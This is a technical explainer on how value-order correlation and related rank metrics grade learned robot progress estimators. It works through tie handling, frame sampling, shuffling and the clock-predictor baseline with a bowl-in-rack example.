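# Temporal-ordering metrics for learned robot progress estimators

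## What is a robot progress estimator, and why grade it by frame order?

A robot progress estimator is a learned model that takes video of a robot and a description of its task, and outputs a number for how much of the task is done. Roboticists also call it a value model or a progress reward model, and use its output to train robots, sort training data and catch failures while a robot is working. A temporal-ordering metric is an easy way to grade the model. It ranks the frames of a video, usually of a successful attempt, by predicted progress and measures how closely that ranking matches their order in the video.

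In one example task, a two-armed robot stands at a table with a bowl and a dish rack and is instructed to put the bowl in the rack. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) includes this task in its real-robot experiments and introduces the best-known ordering metric.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions. It takes in the robot's observations, mainly camera images, and outputs the next arm movement. Policies are often trained by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely to put the bowl in the rack while the system records the images and movements. Each successful recording is called an expert demonstration, and the policy is trained to match the operator's actions. A recording of the policy trying the task by itself is called a rollout, whether or not it succeeds.

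A policy that only copies demonstrations can at best match them, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues point out in *π\*0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. A reward is a number that rates a step or an outcome. The value of a moment is the total reward the robot can expect from then on, and a model that estimates it is called a "value model".

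The simplest reward for the bowl task is 1 if the bowl ends up in the rack and 0 if it does not. This reward carries very little information about the middle of the attempt. A rollout in which the robot carries the bowl to the rack but misses by a centimetre gets the same 0 as one in which the arms never move. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues for progress estimates mainly on the grounds that a reward based only on the final outcome cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work.

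Engineers can write a more informative reward by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. But engineers have to write a new formula for every task, and the robot needs a way to measure the distance. The alternative is to use one model for many tasks and give it the task description as input. Most current attempts build on large pretrained models, often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Liang and colleagues count 114 methods in the wider family of robot evaluators built on such models.

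### The label t/T and what it takes for granted

Ma and colleagues define progress as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on an observation and a goal. The starting scene has progress 0, and any scene that satisfies the goal has progress 1. The definition doesn't specify the values in between. For example, when the gripper closes on the rim of a bowl, progress could be a third or a half.

Progress labels usually come from elapsed time. If a successful video has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. In a 300-frame video of the bowl task, frame 75 gets 0.25, frame 150 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1, regardless of what those frames show.

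Frame order is an attractive label because nobody has to annotate the videos. Any video of a successful attempt provides hundreds of labelled training examples, and videos held out from training provide a test set that is already labelled.

Grading by frame order assumes that the task advances whenever time does. Few papers state this as openly as Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, who write that they assume a positive correlation between progress and time, and that noisy recordings and near-static stretches can violate it. If the pixels of two frames differ by less than 1%, they count the progress between them as zero. This handles a robot that is standing still, but not one that moves its arms without advancing the task.

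Using t/T as a numerical measure of progress assumes that progress accumulates at a constant rate. An ordering metric needs only the weaker assumption that later frames are further along than earlier ones, by any amount. This is a real advantage, because the slow approach to the bowl and the quick release into the rack are unlikely to contribute to progress in proportion to how long they take.

Even the weaker version fails on real recordings. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows a two-armed robot folding a garment. The robot smooths the cloth, then a grasp slips and wrinkles return, but the time label keeps rising. The paper also explains that this affects training because the label rises by the same amount, H/T, over any H frames of a T-frame video. In the 300-frame bowl example, the label rises by 0.1 over every stretch of 30 frames, including one in which the bowl falls.

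To estimate how common such reversals are, Zhao and colleagues took 150 cloth-folding episodes and replaced each frame's label with an average over similar-looking frames from other episodes. For 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell noticeably over about the next 1.7 seconds. This percentage is an estimate that depends on the matching, because nobody has the true progress values for these videos. The corrected labels still had a 0.98 correlation with elapsed time, partly because the method cannot move any label by more than 0.3. This matters for an ordering test because labels can correlate almost perfectly with time over a whole video and still contain many local reversals.

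The same physical scene can also get different labels in different videos, depending on how long the rest of the recording took. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in T-shirt folding, a fully flattened shirt can carry any label from 0.2 to 0.8, because some shirts need much more flattening than others. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) gives a simpler example with a smaller gap, in which a robot must leave a doll lying on its back. Demonstrations that need only a push last about 17 seconds, and those that also need a flip last about 28. Five seconds before the end, the label is about 0.71 in the shorter demonstrations and 0.82 in the longer ones, even when the doll lies in the same pose. An ordering metric that scores each video separately cannot detect this inconsistency, because the labels rise in both videos.

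Liang and colleagues write that equating achievement with elapsed time holds on successful demonstrations. That seems a fair rule of thumb for short, tidy recordings, but it is too strong an assumption for handling cloth or for precise work. On precise work, *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) argues that human operators make mistakes before succeeding, and that estimators trained on this assumption learn to count those mistakes as progress.

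### What the models output

Progress estimators produce different kinds of output. The most direct is a percentage. Ma and colleagues prompt a VLM for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of 30 shuffled frames. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) consider generated numbers unreliable in openly available models. Their method, *TOPReward*, instead gives the model the video up to a given moment with the statement that it completes the task, and measures the probability that the model's next word is "True".

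Other estimators compare two frames and return a signed number, positive if the later frame shows more progress and negative if it shows less. Zhai and colleagues' model does this, as does the one in *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The latter's output, called a "hop", ranges from −1 to 1. A gain is measured as a fraction of the distance remaining, and a loss as a fraction of the distance already covered. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining 0.6, so the hop is 0.5. Slipping from 0.4 to 0.2 loses half of the 0.4 already covered, so the hop is −0.5. Chaining the hops gives a progress curve that always stays between 0 and 1.

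An older family of estimators scores each frame by its similarity to a goal. The model turns the frame into a list of numbers, does the same with a goal image or a sentence describing the task, and measures how closely the two lists align. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses that similarity directly as a reward, and *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on kitchen videos so that the similarity grows as a task nears its end. Amin and colleagues' value function instead predicts the number of steps left before success, rescaled so that 0 means finished and more negative numbers mean further away.

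These outputs have no common scale, so a hypothetical completion percentage of 60 can't be compared directly with a log-probability of −2.3. But each method can supply one number per frame, after adding up the signed steps where necessary, and the frames can then be ranked by those numbers. That makes rank a convenient basis for comparing estimators with different kinds of output.

### Where the estimates go

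The obvious use of a progress estimator is as a reward. Zhai and colleagues used their model's signed comparisons as feedback while robots practised four real tasks, and success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Tan and colleagues first adapted their model to a new task with one demonstration. A policy then went from near-zero to 95% success in about 150 rollouts, which took roughly an hour of robot time.

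Researchers also use progress estimates to select and weight the data a policy learns from. In SARM, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to stretches of demonstration in which predicted progress rose. Their policy folded a T-shirt from a flattened start in 83% of trials, compared with 8% for plain imitation. Ma and colleagues use estimates to judge whole datasets, discard attempts that look like failures, and weight single steps within a demonstration. Discarding failed attempts is a form of success detection because it requires judging whether each recorded attempt succeeded.

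Progress estimators can also monitor a robot during a run. *Robometer* (2026) flags a failure when predicted progress drops sharply, as after a spill, or when it stops rising. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose reward model to determine when a person should step in and correct the robot.

Nearly all of these uses depend on what the estimator does when something goes wrong, such as when the bowl slips. A monitor that has been accurate only on smooth successes is of little help in those cases.

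### Why a cheap test was wanted

The most convincing way to judge an estimator would be to train policies with it and count their successes. Ma and colleagues call this "very expensive" for a model meant to cover hundreds of tasks, and note that a researcher may not have access to many of the robots. The results would also be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy's success depends on how it explores, on its architecture and on how the experimenters reset the scene, so a better policy is weak evidence of a faithful estimator.

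A second option is to have people label progress by hand and measure the estimator's error against those labels. Zhang and colleagues describe dense manual labelling as costly, subjective and hard to scale. For SARM, annotators watched each video and marked the first and last frame of every subtask, along with serious mistakes, and incomplete or faulty recordings were then discarded. The team still based the labels within each subtask on elapsed time, interpolating over frame numbers.

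In practice, researchers plotted a few curves and inspected them by eye. In the LIV paper, Ma and colleagues plotted the distance between each frame and the goal for a handful of human and robot videos and checked that it fell over time. One curve, from a robot putting a hat on a bottle, had a bump in the middle. The robot had lifted the hat higher than it needed to, and the researchers took the bump as a sign that the model had detected the inefficient movement. A person inspecting a curve can make that kind of allowance, but the method does not scale, and researchers can easily choose videos that flatter their model.

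The 2024 paper, by the same lead author, quantified this inspection with value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's predictions on the frames of an expert video and the frames' chronological order. VOC ranges from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. It requires no robot, trained policy or human progress labels, so Ma and colleagues could compute it on 1,000 videos from 50 existing robot datasets and another 500 covering 250 two-armed household tasks.

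VOC lowers a model's score if its prediction dips when the robot lifts the hat too high, although the person looking at the plot counted that dip in the model's favor.

Ma and colleagues reason that expert videos show steadily rising progress, so a good estimator should score high on them. But a high score does not prove that an estimator is good because, as Liang and colleagues observe, any output that rises with time passes the test. The extreme case is a clock predictor, which ignores the images, outputs the elapsed time and gets a perfect 1 on every video.

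On a clean recording of the bowl going into the rack, elapsed time and real progress rise together, so a frame-order score can't distinguish an estimator that tracks progress from one that tracks only time. Time keeps rising but progress does not when the gripper closes on air, the bowl slides back out of the rack, or the robot successfully racks a plate instead. A test built only from successful demonstrations contains few or no such moments.

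## How is value-order correlation calculated, and what moves the score?

Researchers calculate value-order correlation (VOC) for each video and then average the scores over many videos. The usual formula leaves some decisions open, such as how to rank two equal predictions, and these decisions can change a score from about 0.5 to 1.

### From a video to a score

Ma and colleagues sample 30 frames from every video, regardless of its length or frame rate, so that findings from different datasets are comparable. They shuffle the frames and give them to their VLM along with the opening frame, labelled as 0% complete. The evaluator then uses a record of the shuffle to put the predicted percentages back in filming order, giving a list v₁, v₂, …, v_T with T = 30.

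The evaluator then ranks the predictions, giving rank 1 to the lowest and rank T to the highest. VOC is the correlation between these ranks, r₁ to r_T, and the frame numbers 1 to T. With Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, the formula is:

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − m)(i − m) / √[Σ(rᵢ − m)² × Σ(i − m)²], where m = (T + 1)/2

Here m is both the average rank and the average frame number. The top of the fraction is large and positive when late frames have high ranks. If all T predictions are different, the formula simplifies to:

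ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(rᵢ − i)² / (T³ − T)

The score then depends only on how far each frame's place in the ranking is from its place in the video. Because the formula squares those distances, one frame eight places off lowers the score as much as 64 frames each one place off.

Ma and colleagues write the metric in a slightly different way:

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(v₁, …, v_T), (1, …, T))

Argsort is a standard programming operation that lists the positions of values in order from the smallest value to the largest. Suppose three frames have predictions 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Their ranks are 2, 3, 1, but argsort gives 3, 1, 2 because frame 3 has the lowest prediction, followed by frame 1 and then frame 2. Both lists have a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with 1, 2, 3. They match because both lists encode the same pairs of frame number and rank with the two variables swapped, and swapping the variables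 does not change a correlation. The published formula therefore equals Spearman's correlation whenever no two predictions are equal.

The formula does not specify which rank correlation to use. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025), an open benchmark that repeats the original method with other VLMs, describes the correlation as "Spearman or Kendall". Its *Task Completion Leaderboard* specifies Spearman, as does the TOPReward paper (Chen and colleagues).

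### Ten frames of the bowl task

For ten frames from an attempt to put a bowl in a dish rack, the clock predictor outputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. These outputs have ranks 1 to 10, so every distance rᵢ − i is zero and the VOC is 1.

A success detector might output 0 for the first nine frames and 1 for the last, when the bowl is in the rack. The nine tied predictions occupy places 1 to 9, and the standard treatment gives each of them the average of those places, which is rank 5. The last frame gets rank 10. The average rank is 5.5, so the ranks deviate from it by −0.5 nine times and by 4.5 once. The squared deviations sum to 22.5, compared with 82.5 for the frame numbers. The numerator is also 22.5, so the correlation is 22.5/√(22.5 × 82.5) = 0.52.

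A model that uses five evenly spaced grades, with two frames at each grade, scores 0.98. Its ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and so on up to 9.5. Going from two output levels to five therefore raises the score nearly to its maximum, as long as the grades divide the video evenly.

The attempt succeeds in these three cases. Suppose instead that the robot grips the bowl by frame 5 and then gets stuck. An accurate estimator outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then stays at 0.5 to the end. Frames 5 to 10 tie at rank 7.5, which lowers the score to 0.89. The clock predictor's output keeps rising while the robot is stuck, so it scores 1.

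A setback has a much larger effect. Suppose progress rises from 0.1 to 0.8 over eight frames, and then the robot knocks the bowl onto the floor, farther from the rack than where it started. An accurate estimator outputs 0.05 for the last two frames. Those two frames share the lowest ranks, and each of the first eight moves up by two. The score is 0.02, about the average for random numbers, although every prediction is correct. If the bowl had landed back at its starting point and the estimator had returned to exactly 0.1, the score would be 0.13. The clock predictor again scores 1 in both cases.

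VOC was designed for expert videos, and neither of these recordings is one. Ma and colleagues expect a good estimator to score low on a poor attempt, and they use low scores to find poor data. But a low score indicates poor data only if the estimator is already known to be good. Anyone using VOC to choose between two estimators on these recordings would pick the one that ignores the images.

### What the score ignores

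Rank correlations use only the order of the predictions. Applying a strictly increasing function to every prediction, such as dividing by 100 or squaring when all predictions are positive, preserves their order and any ties, so the ranks and the score don't change.

Because VOC uses only the order of the predictions, it does not test calibration, meaning whether a prediction of 60% corresponds to a task that is 60% done. Dividing the clock predictor's outputs by 100 gives the last frame of a finished task a prediction of 1%, but the score is still 1. For the same reason, *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 35 simulated and real two-armed tasks, can score one model on its predicted seconds remaining, with the sign reversed, and another on a log-probability.

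Chen and colleagues rescale each episode's log-probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, partly to make VOC easier to interpret. This common step doesn't change VOC, apart from possible rounding effects, because VOC depends only on the order of the predictions. It does change how the curves look. Unless an episode's predictions are all equal, its curve now runs from about 0 to about 1, even if the robot never came close to finishing. Chen and colleagues use the raw values to compare whole episodes.

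The size of each step doesn't affect VOC either. Raising the clock predictor's outputs to the fourth power gives a sequence that begins 0.0001, 0.0016 and ends 0.6561, 1. The last step is now more than 200 times as large as the first, but VOC is still 1. Step size matters when the estimates are used for training. Ma and colleagues weight each action in a demonstration by exp(τ(v_{k+1} − v_k)), where the constant τ sets how strongly the weights respond to a predicted gain. The original clock gives every action the same weight, while the fourth-power version gives the final actions far more, so two estimators with a perfect VOC can weight the same training data very differently.

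Small errors can lower the score as much as large ones. In the setback example, the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.05. An estimate that rose from 0.50 to 0.57 and then fell to 0.49 for the last two frames would have the same ranks and the same score of 0.02. On a successful video, that small drop might just be noise.

### Ties and constant outputs

Ties are common in practice. A model that answers in whole percentages can easily repeat one across 30 frames, and some reward models have only five possible outputs. If predictions never fall, Spearman's correlation with averaged ranks depends only on the sizes of the tied groups:

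ρ = √[1 − Σ(k³ − k)/(T³ − T)]

where k is the number of frames in each group. The stalled robot has one group of six, so the score is √(1 − 210/990) = 0.89.

The published formula behaves differently because argsort has to put tied frames in some order. A stable sort keeps equal values in their input order. If the predictions are back in filming order before the sort, tied frames are listed from earliest to latest, which is the order that scores highest. The success detector's score rises from 0.52 to 1, and the scores for the five grades and the stalled robot also rise to 1. Even a constant predictor, which outputs 0.5 for every frame, scores 1.

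If the code sorts the shuffled predictions before looking up their frame numbers, ties follow the random order of the shuffle. A constant predictor then gets a different score on each video. These scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 for 30-frame videos.

Averaged ranks avoid both problems but leave the score undefined for a constant predictor. All its ranks are equal, so their deviations are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Liu and colleagues define the score as zero in this case. They also report scores, multiplied by 100, for several artificial predictors. A constant predictor gets 0.00, one that draws random numbers gets 0.21, and one that rises linearly with time gets 100.00. Publishing these control scores is good practice because they show readers how the benchmark treats ties and predictors that only track elapsed time.

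General-purpose statistical code usually works from the values rather than from argsort. For example, the evaluation-metric code on PyTorch's *spearman correlation* page passes raw predictions to SciPy's Spearman function, which averages tied ranks and returns "not a number" for a constant list. The evaluator then has to decide how to handle that video, and this decision can affect the average score more than the choice of model. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on half of its videos and outputs a constant on the other half. Its average is 0.4 if constants count as zero, 0.8 if the evaluator drops those videos, and 0.9 if a stable argsort gives them a score of 1.

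Chen and colleagues' results show signs of this problem. They ran Ma and colleagues' prompting method on Molmo2-8B, a small open VLM, and its VOC was exactly 0.000 on most of 33 datasets, each with 20 episodes. Random predictions would have produced scores that varied around zero by several hundredths. The average error across these datasets was 0.500, which is the error a model would get by always predicting 0% or always predicting 100% when the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The most likely explanation is that the model gave the same answer for every frame, or no usable answer, and the code recorded a zero. If the answers were constant, a stable argsort would have given the model a perfect VOC.

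### Spearman, Kendall and Pearson

Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of frames that the predictions put in the right order, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order, and divides the result by a number that depends on the variant. Ten frames make 45 pairs. In the setback example, 28 pairs are in the right order, 16 are reversed and one is tied. Tau-a divides by all 45 pairs. Tau-b corrects for ties and gives (28 − 16)/√(44 × 45) = 0.27.

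Kendall's correlation is much higher than Spearman's 0.02 because it counts each reversed pair once, however far apart the frames are. Spearman's squares how far each frame is out of place, and the two frames after the fall contribute about 80% of the total in this example. A few badly misplaced frames therefore lower Spearman's correlation more than Kendall's.

Pearson's correlation uses the predictions themselves instead of their ranks, so it equals 1 only if the predictions rise in a straight line with time. An estimator that puts every frame in the right order still scores below 1 if its predictions follow a curve, as the fourth-power clock's do. With ten frames, a perfectly ordered video can score as low as 0.52 when nearly all of the rise happens in the first or last step.

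The table gives all of these scores for the same ten frames.

| Predictions | Spearman, tied ranks averaged | Published formula, stable sort | Kendall tau-b | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock, fourth power | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Success detector | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Five even grades | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Truthful, stall from frame 5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
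| Truthful, setback at frame 9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Constant | undefined | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

The clock predictor gets a perfect score in every column, so choosing a different correlation does not remove that weakness. Pearson makes it slightly worse, because an estimator that orders the frames correctly scores below the clock predictor if its values don't rise at a constant rate.

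*Robometer* uses the name VOC for the Pearson correlation between predicted rewards and time steps. This measure suits the paper's model, which trains on labels that rise linearly from 0 to 1 in expert videos. The paper also reports Kendall's tau-a, but uses it to compare whole attempts at a task rather than frames within a video. It checks whether ranking attempts by their final predicted reward puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in that order.

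Chen and colleagues report Kendall's tau-b and Pearson alongside VOC, but they calculate these two against annotations of task completion instead of frame order. A gap between their VOC and Kendall scores could therefore come from either the statistic or the reference. The choice of metric can also affect which model scores higher. On their own benchmark, TOPReward with a 32-billion-parameter VLM beats the Robometer model on VOC, 0.864 to 0.858, but trails it on Pearson, 0.824 to 0.861.

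Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues report a VOC of 0.942 for TOPReward with the 8-billion-parameter version of the same VLM. *Robometer* reports 0.40 for TOPReward with a VLM of the same family and size, on its own set of unfamiliar robots and scenes. The two results use different videos and different statistics. TOPReward outputs a log-probability, which need not rise linearly, so the use of Pearson correlation may explain some of the gap, but the two averages are not enough to determine how much.

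### How many frames

The number of sampled frames varies between studies. Ma and colleagues use 30, while Budzianowski and colleagues use 15 because some of the open models they test can't take in more images at once. The robotics library LeRobot includes a version of Chen and colleagues' method that calculates a score at 15 points in each episode, which matches the original code according to LeRobot's documentation.

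Fewer frames make the score for a single video noisier. If predictions are unrelated to filming order and have no ties, Spearman's correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(T − 1) for T frames, which is 0.19 for 30 frames and 0.27 for 15. Averaging over more videos reduces this noise. The standard deviation of a dataset's average is about 0.04 for both Ma and colleagues' 20 videos of 30 frames and Budzianowski and colleagues' 50 videos of 15 frames. In Budzianowski and colleagues' study, the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family scored 0.02 on a door-opening dataset, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

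The frame count also changes the score of a model with few output levels. For a detector that switches on only at the last sampled frame, the formula for tied groups reduces to √(3/(T + 1)), which gives 0.52 with ten frames, 0.43 with 15 and 0.31 with 30. The score depends on the share of frames in which the detector is on. With 30 frames, a detector that is on for the last three scores 0.52 again, and one that switches on halfway through scores 0.87. A recording that continues after the bowl is in the rack can therefore raise the score of a model that recognises only success.

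Sparse sampling can miss short events. Thirty evenly spaced frames from a 28-second demonstration are almost a second apart, and 15 frames are two seconds apart. If a grasp slips and the robot recovers between two samples, neither the slip nor the model's response to it affects VOC.

Some evidence suggests that sampling density affects rankings less than it affects individual scores. Liu and colleagues halved and doubled the density for Cycle-VOC, a variant that also plays the video backwards, and the ranking of the four models they tested did not change. They did not run this check on ordinary VOC, and four models is a small sample.

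### Averaging over videos

A model's published VOC is usually an average over videos, and the weighting differs between studies. Chen and colleagues average over datasets in one experiment and over 497 episodes in another. Liu and colleagues average over simulated tasks and real-world tasks separately, then weight the two averages equally. Since they have 15 simulated tasks and 20 real ones, each simulated task counts for a third more than each real one.

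The choice of datasets has a larger effect. In Budzianowski and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 on door opening and 0.33 on videos from a mobile household robot, with the same prompt and number of frames. An overall average therefore depends as much on the mix of videos as on the model. Chen and colleagues selected 33 datasets they considered high quality from a collection of 50, so their averages are not directly comparable with those of Ma and colleagues, who sampled from all 50.

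Missing answers can greatly distort a model's average score. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a VLM that refuses to answer, or answers in the wrong format, gets −1 for that video, the same score as a model that perfectly reverses the order. If a model scores 0.8 on 15 videos and refuses the other five, its average is 0.35. Both VLMs they tried averaged exactly −1 on one dataset, which is hard to explain unless neither gave a usable answer for any of its 20 videos.

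Those refusals make some low scores harder to interpret. RoboNet, a collection of robot recordings made largely without a human operator, averages −0.85 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues attribute this to exploratory data that lacks a smooth temporal structure, but predictions on videos with no recoverable order should average about zero. An average of −0.85 requires either consistent reversal or many refusals. The same dataset averages 0.24 with GPT-4o, so refusals are the more plausible explanation. The median is less sensitive to refusals, and Ma and colleagues use it for their 250 two-armed tasks, where the median VOC is 0.12.

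That median rises to 0.37 when the prompt includes one solved example of the task, with the same VLM and test videos. Prompt formatting can have an even larger effect. When Chen and colleagues wrapped their prompt in the standard chat format of an 8-billion-parameter VLM, the model's mean VOC over three datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500. A VOC score therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a low score may reflect a poor prompt rather than an inability to recognize progress.

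## Does shuffling the frames stop a model from counting time?

The order of frames in the prompt can also change a VOC score. A VLM that receives 30 frames in filming order can act as a clock predictor by writing 30 rising percentages. Ma and colleagues found that a VLM tends to do this with ordinary video, producing nearly straight rising lines for good and bad attempts alike. They suggest this happens because VLMs learn from videos in chronological order, which makes the order itself a cue. The model's earlier answers may add to the problem, because 40 is the easiest continuation after 10, 20 and 30.

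Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames so that a frame's position in the prompt carries no information about time. Shuffling doesn't remove visual cues about time from the frames, and most later estimators process video in a way that rules out shuffling.

### How GVL works

GVL requires no training because it is a prompt for an existing VLM. The prompt names the task, shows the opening frame, and tells the model that the sampled frames after it are in random order. For each frame, the model writes a short description and then a whole-number percentage. In symbols:

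v_π(1), …, v_π(T) = VLM(o_π(1), …, o_π(T); task, o₁)

Here o₁ to o_T are the frames in filming order, π is the random shuffle and v is the predicted progress.

Suppose five frames of the bowl task appear in the order 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, and the model ignores them and outputs 20, 40, 60, 80, 100. In filming order, the predictions are 40, 100, 80, 20, 60, which gives a VOC of −0.2. The average VOC over many random shuffles is zero, whereas the same five numbers would score 1 without shuffling.

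The opening frame stays in place because many robot videos look just as plausible backwards. A half-open drawer, for example, could be opening or closing. A model that recovers the right sequence but in reverse scores −1, and a fixed starting point helps prevent that. A written instruction can also reveal the direction, but some datasets have none. For those, Ma and colleagues supplied the last frame as the goal, so the model had both the first and last frames before rating the ones in between.

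The model gives its percentages one at a time, with access to all the frames and its earlier answers. Ma and colleagues chose this to make the answers consistent. Value models are normally trained to give consistent values to neighbouring moments, but a general-purpose VLM has had no such training. If it has already rated one frame at 50%, it is less likely to give 50% to a frame that shows more of the task done. Shuffling means that consecutive answers belong to frames from different parts of the video, so continuing a number pattern no longer produces the right order.

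The prompt can also include solved examples, which are shuffled frames from other recordings with their percentages filled in. Ma and colleagues used up to five examples, totaling 150 images. The examples helped even when they showed a person doing the task by hand, and those from a different task helped less. The percentages in the examples come from elapsed time, so they also show the model that progress accumulates at a constant rate.

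### Removing the shuffle, or the other frames

Ma and colleagues ran GVL with and without shuffling on six simulated two-armed tasks, using a policy that succeeded in about half of its attempts. With shuffling, the VOC scores of failed attempts spread roughly evenly over the whole range, while successful attempts had a clearly different distribution. Without shuffling, the two distributions were nearly the same. The individual prediction curves also varied from video to video with shuffling, but followed the same few rising lines without it.

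Removing the shuffle therefore inflates VOC but makes the estimator less useful. Anyone who compared the two versions by their scores on successful demonstrations could easily choose the worse one.

Shuffling separates successful attempts from failed ones only modestly. When Ma and colleagues classified an attempt as successful if its VOC exceeded 0.5, they were right 71% of the time, or 75% with one solved example in the prompt. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

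A second experiment used the same VLM but showed it only one frame at a time. On data from RT-1, a large collection of demonstrations by a single-armed robot, the average VOC was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method. With only one frame, the model can neither count frames nor compare them. The result suggests that much of GVL's ordering ability comes from comparing frames rather than from recognising how complete a task looks in a single frame. However, the experiment removed both the other frames and the model's earlier answers, so it does not establish which of them the model needs.

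### What the pictures still reveal

Comparing frames is a sensible way to judge progress, but it also lets a model sort them without considering the task. As the robot carries the bowl to the rack, its arm moves farther from where it started and the bowl leaves its original spot. A model could recover most of the filming order by ranking frames by how little they resemble the opening frame, and it would get the same order if the instruction were to wipe the table. Over a long recording, changing daylight gives a similar cue, and a VLM can read a wall clock or time stamp if one is visible.

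Sorting frames by resemblance works best when everything moves in one direction. If the arm reaches out and then retraces its path, its distance from the starting pose rises and then falls, and sorting by that distance scores zero when the movement is symmetrical. But if the robot left the bowl in the rack, the bowl's position still distinguishes the outward frames from the return frames. This shortcut therefore has a good chance of working on tidy pick-and-place demonstrations, which are common in robot datasets.

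Ma and colleagues acknowledge that image similarity alone can produce values that rise with time. On datasets where the last frame served as the goal, GVL scored only slightly higher than LIV, an older model that measures how closely each frame matches a goal. On datasets with written goals, LIV's predictions were no better than random and GVL scored much higher, which is better evidence that GVL does more than match images.

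If GVL only sorted frames by appearance, changing the instruction would not affect its VOC. Ma and colleagues paired videos from 13 tasks with the descriptions of all 13. With shuffling, the correct description produced the highest average VOC for nine tasks, whereas without it VOC was high whatever the description. Shuffling evidently makes the model use the instruction more. However, the model often refused to rate mismatched videos, and Ma and colleagues' other experiments score a refusal as −1. Some of the gap between correct and incorrect descriptions may therefore come from refusals, which are useful but do not show that the model's percentages depend on the task described when it does answer.

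Shuffling also discards the order of events, which an estimator sometimes needs. Ma and colleagues warn that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a single correct order, which may not include wiping or stirring. The third stroke of a cloth can look exactly like the first, and only the order of events shows how many strokes came before.

### Estimators that read up to the present

GVL needs the whole video before it can estimate progress at any frame. But a robot needs estimates while it is learning or working, based on what its cameras have recorded so far. Most of the specialised robot models that Liu and colleagues tested take such a partial video, called a prefix, and estimate progress at its last frame. To draw a progress curve, the evaluator runs the model on longer and longer prefixes.

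TOPReward, from Chen and colleagues, is one of these models, and it receives each prefix in chronological order. Scoring the prefixes in a random order would not change their scores, because the model handles each one separately. Shuffling the frames inside a prefix would make progress harder to judge, since the same frames could show a robot putting a bowl down or picking it up. The model could also still estimate elapsed time from the number of frames, which shuffling leaves unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' setup, TOPReward receives about two frames per second, so a 20-second prefix contains about twice as many frames as a 10-second one, unless it reaches the model's frame limit.

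A model that always receives the same number of frames can't use the frame count to tell time, but the frames still contain information about how much time has passed. Liu and colleagues give Robometer eight evenly spaced frames from each prefix. The frames are one second apart in a seven-second prefix and four seconds apart in a 28-second prefix, so neighbouring frames tend to differ more as the prefix gets longer. A model could learn to associate larger differences with greater progress.

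### Frame counting in ordinary video

Researchers working on ordinary video encountered the same problem before GVL. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks trained to predict how much of an activity was complete had learned anything from the images. The networks did not know how long a video would last, so they could not divide the current frame number by the total.

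The study tested three published networks and two simpler ones on three datasets: short clips of 24 activities such as cliff diving, videos of people making breakfast, and recordings of gallbladder surgery. The main control was frame counting, which uses no image data. For frame 200 of a new video, for example, it predicts the average progress at frame 200 across all training videos that are at least that long.

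De Boer and colleagues then replaced every frame with random noise and retrained the networks. All five networks did at least as well with noise as with real images on the breakfast videos, and four of the five did on the activity clips. Networks with a memory could still count the noisy frames, and their errors approached those of the frame-counting control, while those without a memory always predicted 50%. Real images did help on the surgery videos, where two networks with a memory slightly outperformed frame counting, perhaps because the appearance of particular instruments marks the stages of the operation.

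In a second experiment, the researchers trained the networks on random segments played at varying speeds, so that a frame's place in the segment no longer indicated progress. On the activity clips, all the networks then performed only as well as always answering 50%. Their performance should have dropped little if they had been relying on the images.

The networks could use images when the images showed progress clearly. De Boer and colleagues generated 1,000 tiny videos of a progress bar filling at an uneven speed, with lengths from 19 to 145 frames. Every network did better than frame counting, which was off by 12.9 percentage points on average. Always predicting 50% was off by 25 points, and random guessing by 33.3. The researchers concluded that the problem was the real datasets, which contained too little visual evidence of progress.

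The study used much smaller networks than today's VLMs and measured average error rather than frame order, so its numbers do not apply to robot estimators. Its control is still useful, because feeding an estimator noise, or the same opening frame repeated many times, would show whether its output rises simply because the input is longer.

### Taking clocks out of the input

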